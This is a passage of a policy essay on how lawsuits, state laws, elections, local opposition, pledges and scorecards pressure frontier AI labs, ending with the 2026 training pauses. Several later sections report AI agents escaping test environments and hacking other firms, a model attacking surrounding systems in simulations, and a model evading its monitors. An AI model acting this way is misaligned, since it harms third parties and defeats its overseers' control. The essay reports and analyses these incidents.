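Bonta's office has leverage over OpenAI, as it showed when it and Delaware's attorney general kept the nonprofit in control of the company. But a nuisance case may take years, long enough that a frontier lab could replace its models many times before it ends. Santa Clara County brought one against makers of lead paint in 2000, other Californian cities and counties joined it, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

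Four days before Bonta sued, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed a more ambitious case in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they are asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The defendants are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

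The nonprofits' case looks weaker than the state's. An attorney general can sue under the unfair-competition law on the public's behalf, but since 2004 a private plaintiff has had to show that it lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court let a medical association meet this test by pointing to staff time it had diverted to fight a practice, so the nonprofits may be able to do the same. They would still have to persuade a judge to halt an industry because of harm that has mostly not happened yet. Courts are used to compensating people for injuries and stopping specific conduct, while legislatures normally decide how fast a whole technology should advance.

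The European Commission has the clearest authority over the labs. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

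These powers may have a gap because the AI Act exempts research. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts the testing in question beyond the Commission's reach, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, a model could go unregulated during the months when its developer knows least about it. Product law usually applies when a company puts something on sale, but an AI agent can break into another company's servers before then.

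### What the companies got out of the state laws

Two American states have passed laws written specifically for frontier labs. Lawmakers weakened both on the way.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He signed its successor, SB 53, a year later. An earlier draft of SB 53 had required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic then endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked California to treat a lab as compliant if it had signed up to federal safety testing or the EU's code of practice. It got a narrower provision that lets the state accept a federal incident report in place of a state one.

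New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a clause forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to cut parts of it and rewrite it along the lines of California's law.

| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as revised | SB 53 |
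|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

The sponsors kept the shorter reporting deadline and gained a new state office to oversee the labs, but they lost the only clause that could have stopped a release. By the time of the rewrite, the public debate was over because the bill had passed and newspapers had reported it. Few voters follow changes between drafts at that stage, which gives companies with lawyers and lobbyists an advantage.

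California's SB 53 has been binding since 1 January 2026, and the revised RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53's main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and take in over $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or pauses. They must also report serious incidents to the state and regularly send it summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in using their models internally. They may not punish staff who report such dangers, and they must give staff an anonymous channel for doing so. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter by former OpenAI employees had asked companies for similar protections, and the reply pointed to an existing hotline.

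These duties are modest, but they let the attorney general take a lab to court for breaking its own safety framework. Before 2026 the framework was voluntary, and a lab that ignored it risked only criticism. But the state still doesn't decide what the framework says, and a lab can change a burdensome rule if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, and it is negligible for OpenAI or Google. The law may matter more because it creates a public record that a prosecutor could use in a larger case about deception.

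### Efforts to override the states

Companies that dislike a state law can also ask Congress to override it. They have a fair point about the cost of following fifty sets of rules, and a single strong national law could protect more people than a few state ones. But the main proposal of 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years without setting a national safety standard. The House of Representatives approved it in May, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July.

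In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks later.

Meanwhile, people from the industry were raising money through super PACs to change who sits in Congress. These campaign committees may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominated. Leading the Future favours light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, as well as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election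 bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the money is not spent on elections, and that Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. Much of it went into one primary, in which Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination for a Manhattan seat. Sledge counted $21.3 million spent for and against him, about 42% of what the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent on primaries. Stan gives a slightly higher total, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public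 First in his favour.

Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the race removed one supporter of regulation and probably elected another. Other legislators may still have taken the race as a warning that writing a bill like RAISE could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising, an effect that election returns can't measure.

The networks became more cautious as the general election approached. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in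 politics was clearly not working.

The most dramatic figures on these losses are easy to misread. Molly White, who tracks technology money in politics, found that the side backed by crypto and AI committees had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that $74.7 million had gone to the losing side and $28.3 million to the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing money came from the cryptocurrency industry and went to one Senate race in Ohio. Anthropic's allies also had mixed results, as they helped unseat a Republican in Colorado but had backed a Republican who lost in an Alabama primary.

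Democrats also won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so Republicans backed by either AI network would have struggled anyway. The results show that AI money couldn't rescue candidates in a bad year for their party, but not that voters punished candidates for taking it. Legislators now have less reason to fear such spending than they did in 2025.

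### A bill to ban superintelligence

The furthest-reaching demand so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the definitions would cover systems people already use.

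In November Casar called for the next Congress to prioritize a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That might be easier to pass, but it would also be hard to define. AI already writes much of the labs' code, so legislators would have to say when ordinary assistance becomes self-improvement.

The bill has not become law, and its chances in the next Congress look poor. Democrats will control both houses, but President Trump has argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. If he vetoed a ban, supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override him. With this bill, opponents of frontier development have moved from open letters to draft legislation in a few years, but companies still don't need a permit to train a model.

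Bills that fail can still affect companies, since a lab may accept a mild rule to avoid a harsh one. SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 in this way. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but the legislature had passed it, so the labs knew that legislators were willing to support a law that strict. The superintelligence bill has had no obvious effect of this kind so far.

### Data centres, where residents have a veto

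Data centres need land, power and water, and a local council usually has to approve the land use. Residents often object, and in an NBC News exit poll 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). That roughly equalled the total for all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported that opponents blocked or delayed 45 more, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter. That was fewer than in the first quarter, but still more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in the second. It had found 843 opposition groups in 49 states.

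These totals combine cancelled and delayed projects, and a developer turned away by one town may build in another. Nobody has shown how much computing power the opposition has prevented. Data Center Watch is part of 10a Labs, which sells the detailed reports, so it has some interest in the conflict looking large. The overall pattern is still hard to dispute, because the November election results fit it too.

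Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that month, across ten states. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had supported it. They also approved an outright ban on data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four other Ohio towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Illinois measures were advisory.

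State politicians have also responded. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban early in 2026, and New York later launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that AI companies use. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told the environmental regulator in September to halt data-centre permits. His order looks like a concession to forestall a worse outcome, though it came from a politician rather than a company. He still lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who blamed him for the speed of construction and wants a moratorium until the state passes laws on water and electricity. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won the Senate race, wants to end a state tax exemption for data centres that may cost Texas $3.3 billion.

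These decisions could eventually affect the labs. Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity, according to Stanciuc. A 6,400-megawatt site meant mostly for Anthropic is under construction in Texas. But a moratorium on new permits may not apply to projects that already have permits, and the Texas legislature has until the middle of 2027 to pass any restrictions.

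### How Saline Township lost its veto

A council's refusal can also fail to hold. Saline Township, Michigan, has 2,277 residents and had no industrial land in 2025. The developer Related Digital wanted to build a data centre on farmland there, with Oracle and OpenAI behind the project. On 10 September 2025 the township board voted 4 to 1 against rezoning the site. Related Digital sued two days later (Planet Detroit, 2025).

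The company accused the township of exclusionary zoning, which means unreasonably shutting out a legitimate use of land. The township had no industrial area, which made that argument hard to answer. Lawyers warned the board that the developer could add a claim for damages, and residents heard about another Michigan community that had lost $50 million in a zoning dispute. The trustees approved a settlement within a month. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, called the deal "the lesser of two evils" and said the vote should not be taken as support for the project, according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025).

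Saline gained terms it can enforce, because the settlement is a consent judgment, an agreement that a court enters as its own order.

- The developer pays $8 million for fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for community projects.
- It may not cool the site with water, and it has to keep noise below 55 decibels.
- It promised not to expand the facility.

The payments total $14 million, or 0.2% of the project's cost, which ClickOnDetroit (2026) put at $7 billion in January. One resident told Planet Detroit that the sum was "probably a joke for them". The developer also expects the project to bring the township at least $1.6 million a year in tax revenue.

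Residents continued their opposition and in January 2026 hoped to force a referendum on the rezoning, but the board reversed the rezoning itself, which left nothing to vote on. The township's attorney said at the board's meeting that the reversal would not affect construction, because the consent judgment still allowed it. By July the estimated cost had grown to nearly $44 billion and Oracle was asking for a tax reduction. The board postponed its vote on that request after residents packed the meeting (Lee, 2026, *Saline Township board delays vote on Oracle tax abatement*). The township could no longer refuse the building, but it could still withhold the tax reduction.

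Lucas thought that other communities might have more room to resist, and Michigan's record since then is mixed. In October 2026, officials in Delhi Township told developers to "cease all efforts" within days of hearing about a possible data centre (House, 2026, *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin*). Two weeks earlier, planners in Van Buren Township had approved Google's one-gigawatt site near Detroit's airport, clearing the last major permitting hurdle (House, 2026, *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*). A local veto seems to work best early, before a developer has bought land and hired lawyers. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes more governments restricting data centres before anyone proposes one, and this may be why.

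### Promises about electricity bills

The companies have tried to answer one of the most common complaints about data centres, that they raise everyone's electricity bills. In January 2026, Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centres, and that it would not seek local property-tax breaks. In February, Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its sites need. On 4 March, after President Trump called for such a commitment, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the new power supply their data centres need.

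The pledges could become a substantive concession, because the companies will give up real money if they keep them, though keeping them would cost much less than not building. The pledges leave out most of what residents complain about, including noise, water and the loss of farmland, which may be why they did so little to calm voters by November. Oracle could sign the pledge in March and ask Saline for a tax reduction a few months later without breaking it.

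*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that companies consult communities without sharing any power with them. It recommends community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer makes enforceable commitments on matters such as jobs and the environment. It concedes that these agreements depend on a community's bargaining power. Saline had little, but it still obtained terms that a judge can enforce. The White House pledge is not enforceable in this way. State utility commissions, which set most electricity rates, would have to write the pledge's terms into their orders before households could rely on them.

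## Public promises and scorecards

Most of AI companies' safety promises, like the White House pledge on electricity, are unenforceable. They can still put pressure on a company by giving outsiders a standard for judging its conduct. A company that falls short may damage its reputation and then lose recruits, customers or the patience of regulators. Breaking a promise may even hurt a company more than never making one, because critics can add dishonesty to their original complaint.

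A public promise can fail to constrain a company. If the wording is vague, nobody can say for certain that the company broke the promise. If nobody checks, a breach stays hidden. The company can also usually rewrite the promise, so it can change the standard before breaching it.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration about safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The administration did not set up a system for checking whether the companies kept their promises.

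In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

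The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between promises.

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | Many companies passed because they make neither; the eight that do averaged 84% |
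| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model. The paper also gives the average for this promise as 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores average 17%.

A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence, so a company with excellent security could still score zero. It may have good reason to hide the details from thieves. But the public then can't tell a company that kept this promise from one that ignored it, so neither company's reputation changes.

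Vaguely worded promises made other scores too generous. The companies had promised to work on "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", and almost any step would meet those promises. Meta got credit for working with child-protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good marketing, as Wang and colleagues point out. Only two showed that their trust and safety teams had real resources or authority. Companies responded to employee letters in a similar way, mostly granting demands that required little sacrifice. The researchers did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed, so the scores can't show that the promises changed anything.

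### Scores that rose and fell

Repeated scorecards are a better test, because companies have time to react to a bad result. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 questions about what they disclose.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024, six months later | 14 | 58 |
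| December 2025 | 13 | 41 |

The rise in transparency scores in 2024 is the best evidence that a public score can influence companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 questions as the first edition, and the average score rose by 21 points in half a year. Part of the gain probably came from the researchers asking companies to submit reports about themselves, which they had not done for the first edition.

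The later fall is harder to interpret because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the questions, made several of them stricter, and added four companies that all scored 32 or less. Without those four, the average would have been about 50, still below the 2024 figure.

Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 but only 30% did in 2025, a drop that a stricter test does not explain. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Among the six companies in every edition, these two ranked first and second in 2023 but fifth and sixth in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. Companies that sell only to other businesses disclosed much more than the rest, perhaps because corporate customers ask more questions before they buy.

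Some information may have moved out of public view. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* found that developers increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws encourage this. Customers and campaigners learn less as a result, though regulators may learn more.

### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies on safety twice a year and says it wants to create "reputational pressure". For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators. The table combines those results with the ones from a year earlier, published in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). An A is worth 4 points.

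| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |

Over the year, four of these companies improved slightly and xAI's score fell by nearly half. In the six months to July 2026, one of the eight companies that the experts graded both times moved up and four moved down.

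The grades reflect the judges' priorities. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the seven judges are prominent researchers and advocates who worry about advanced AI. The French company Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises developers who let others download and adapt their models. These complaints cast more doubt on the level of the grades than on changes in them over time.

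There is little sign that low grades changed what companies did. Only Meta moved up after December, and the Future of Life Institute credited it with progress that included a more detailed safety framework, which is mainly better disclosure. Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI published or updated such frameworks as deadlines in American and European law approached, so the law may explain the improvement better than the grades do. xAI already had a D when the Grok scandal began, and it restricted the image tool only after governments blocked it or opened investigations.

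Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He pointed out that five of the nine companies had answered it, when at first hardly any were interested. But answering a survey is also a form of disclosure, and Tegmark has an obvious interest in believing his index works. A company could have changed course because of a grade without anyone outside knowing.

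Scorecards may have more effect through the people who use them. Wang and colleagues cite research which found that an older ranking of telecoms and technology companies gave campaigners clear, newsworthy facts. The campaigners could then take those facts to people able to withhold something from those companies.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after the protests over Project Maven. It promised not to build weapons, or anything else with the "principal purpose" of injuring people or helping others injure them (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*). It also ruled out technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" (Fortune, 2025).

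Google deleted both promises on 4 February 2025 and gave its reasons in *Responsible AI*, a post by two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that countries were competing to lead in it. They thought democracies should win, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. The new principles have no list of forbidden uses. Google says it will assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks.

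*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the American privacy group EPIC, called the change a broken promise and the new language vague. TechCentral's *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on AI* (2025) said the company had abandoned one of its most important ethical positions. A defender of Google could make a serious argument that the 2018 pledge was a mistake because democracies need good technology to defend themselves. Even if that justifies changing the policy, the change shows that the pledge gave little assurance to anyone who had relied on it.

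Google might have argued that its 2026 Pentagon contract complied with the old pledge, because a general-purpose model such as Gemini is not a technology whose principal purpose is to injure people. Because Google had deleted the pledge, it did not have to make that argument, and employees who opposed the contract could no longer quote a company rule against building weapons.

There is no sign that Google lost customers or revenue by deleting the pledge, and doing so made it easier for the company to accept military work. The pledge lasted more than six years, so it was more than a publicity exercise, but Google gave it up once defence contracts had become far more valuable than Maven.

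### Anthropic's rule on pausing

Anthropic made a more detailed promise in September 2023, when it became the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. If the safeguards were not ready, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

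Anthropic has revised the policy eight times, most recently in July 2026, according to its published list of versions (Anthropic 2026). Some early revisions loosened rules that had proved awkward. In 2024 the company admitted finishing a round of safety tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six (Anthropic 2026). It argued that less frequent tests would be better ones, which may be true. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it amended the standard to exclude theft by a wider group of insiders. The policy does not bind Anthropic tightly if the company can relax a rule after missing it.

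On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons.

- The danger thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but the evidence was too weak to show whether the risk was high.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favoured competitiveness over safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

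Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost. This reasoning is much like the sceptic's argument that a lab that slows down alone will lose its place to a less careful one.

On the same day, Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use, and the company refused to drop its two limits. In the same week, therefore, it gave up one promise that could hurt its business and kept another. This may be because a pause would have held back all its future models while rivals carried on, whereas the military limits seemed at first to affect only one customer.

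### How firm the promise had been

A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic failed to correct this impression.

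Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and asking people to trust its judgement. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, also disliked the change at first, because they thought the promise to pause had made releasing a dangerous model riskier for Anthropic's reputation. They later came to think that openly dropping the promise was better than leaving it in place when the company would not have kept it.

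They also feared that other labs would copy the retreat. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's example can't explain all of this, because in 2025 OpenAI and Meta were already defining acceptable risk partly by what their competitors released.

Anthropic replaced the pause rule with promises of a public Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The reports have included facts that outsiders could hardly have discovered. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in one of them that its filters against bioweapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In the same report,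 it raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low". Its staff were already making heavy use of a stronger, unreleased model at the time, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

The goals have also produced some work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its own filters, almost three months early, after giving itself only moderate odds of success. But Anthropic chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them, which Williams and Freund compare to grading its own homework.

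The rewrite did Anthropic little measurable harm. The experts behind the safety index knew about it and urged the company to reverse it, yet Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place. Nine months later it held a record stock-market listing. It lost the trust of some people who follow safety policy closely, but any wider reaction is impossible to separate from the fight with the Pentagon, which won Anthropic admirers the same week as the rewrite. The company also remains free to pause. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that it delayed its next model in November.

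### Sending in outside reviewers

One way to make empty promises riskier for labs is to have an independent firm check them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how a reviewer could test whether a lab follows its own framework, with light and demanding versions of the review.

| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
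| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | A large accounting firm with specialist experts |
| Evidence | Published policies and organisation charts | Also internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | A summary of the findings |
| If the lab falls short | No delay to its work | Some work waits until the lab complies in key areas |
| Timing | Occasional | Every 12 months |

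The minimalist review could itself become a symbolic concession, and a lab might practise decoupling even with a reviewer on site. The model of concessions suggests how much the reviewer's findings matter. In the invented example, the risk of harm was 0.4 if the company did nothing and 0.1 after a gesture, and the gesture cost more than real change once the remaining risk passed 0.28. Suppose the gesture is a promise the company does not keep, and a reviewer who exposes this puts the risk back to 0.4. If the chance of exposure is q, the risk is 0.1 + 0.3q, so the gesture costs more than real change when q is above 60%.

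If a broken promise angers people more than the original conduct did, and the risk rises to 0.7, a 30% chance of exposure is enough. So a reviewer doesn't have to catch every breach, as long as the public hears about the ones the reviewer catches.

A reviewer who sees a lab's security arrangements could leak them, and Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside firms caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Fees and staff time would burden smaller developers most, and a careless review could give people false reassurance. But employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have hidden from their managers. American industrial plants also kept their promises more often when regulators watched them closely, which suggests that checking helps.

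Anthropic has an outside party check each year whether it follows its main procedures. Independent review of its Risk Reports is required only in narrow circumstances, but since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers. The approval requirement is a useful safeguard because managers could otherwise pick someone lenient.

A compliance review checks only whether a lab follows its rules, not whether the rules are adequate. Anthropic could have passed one the day after it dropped its pause commitment. California's SB 53 does not fully solve this problem. It requires a lab to follow its published framework, but Anthropic complies through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy might not break the law. A lab that can rewrite its framework without anyone else's agreement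 can also remove the clause that provides for the review. A promise is harder to withdraw when another party must agree to the change, as with OpenAI's memorandum with California.

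## The training pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. By December both Anthropic and OpenAI had held back some training anyway, and both gave safety as the reason. Slowing down could harm a lab far more than rewording a contract or restoring an old model, because rivals may overtake it. These pauses are therefore the hardest test of whether outside pressure can change what the companies do.

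The pauses affected two stages of model training. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Both companies continued their other research and their sales.

### A letter that managers signed

On 28 July, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies released a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would need, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

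The letter's signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google head of AI safety Anca Dragan, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

Google employees had gathered about as many signatures that spring against the Pentagon contract, and management ignored them. But they were asking their employer to give up a valuable customer, whereas the July signers asked a government to make slowing down possible at some later date, so no company lost anything by agreeing. The July letter also didn't threaten to withhold labour, since chief executives signed it too. The companies' endorsement therefore can't count as a concession to staff.

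The letter may still have been useful. If managers would like to slow down but fear their rivals, they have good reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Through the joint signing, each company also learned where the others stood, and employees gained a text to quote if their managers later resisted. A less flattering explanation is that asking for tools that don't exist yet lets a company look responsible while it carries on. In the first week of September, five weeks after the letter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all launched or updated leading models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

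### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety. OpenAI described the measures in three 2026 posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra*. Astra was OpenAI's next flagship model, and the July break-in involved a different model.

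| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some research that let models run code or reach the internet, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might have "Critical" hacking abilities, and paused work on it that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause, and said its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold |
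| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days |

Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI announced it was slowing the model down. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

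The new monitoring will cost OpenAI money for longer than the pauses did. Automated systems now monitor all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model rather than update it, so the increase in a training run's total computing is smaller than 20%. If monitored inference made up half of that total, for example, monitoring would add about 10%.

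Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the model that escaped in July had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. So part of what OpenAI adopted in August was a precaution it could have taken earlier.

Astra seems to have been safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the July incident, with production safeguards switched off, Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of cases and Astra in none. But OpenAI credited Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which began in pretraining, so a few weeks' delay can't explain most of it. The company also released Astra with an unsolved problem, acknowledging in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

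### The break-in, the rule or the critics

The break-in, a rule in OpenAI's own safety framework, and criticism from staff and outsiders might have caused these measures. Each seems to explain a different part of the company's response.

The break-in best explains the two-week pause. OpenAI stopped its riskiest research immediately after the break-in and spent the pause strengthening the systems it uses to train models. It concluded only on the night of 6 August that Astra might be Critical, so the rule on Critical models probably did not start the pause.

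OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had underscored the urgency. On the same day, it listed the break-in as one of the two developments behind the changes. The statement to reporters is weak evidence of why OpenAI acted, because a company that might be sued over an attack has a reason to present its precautions as already planned. California did sue OpenAI in November. The statement may still be accurate about the wider programme, which covers many models that had nothing to do with the attack.

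Even so, responding to a break-in differs from responding to lost approval, because a company whose agents have attacked another firm would need to secure its computers even if the public never heard about it. Forlini reports expert estimates that the investigation alone used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power.

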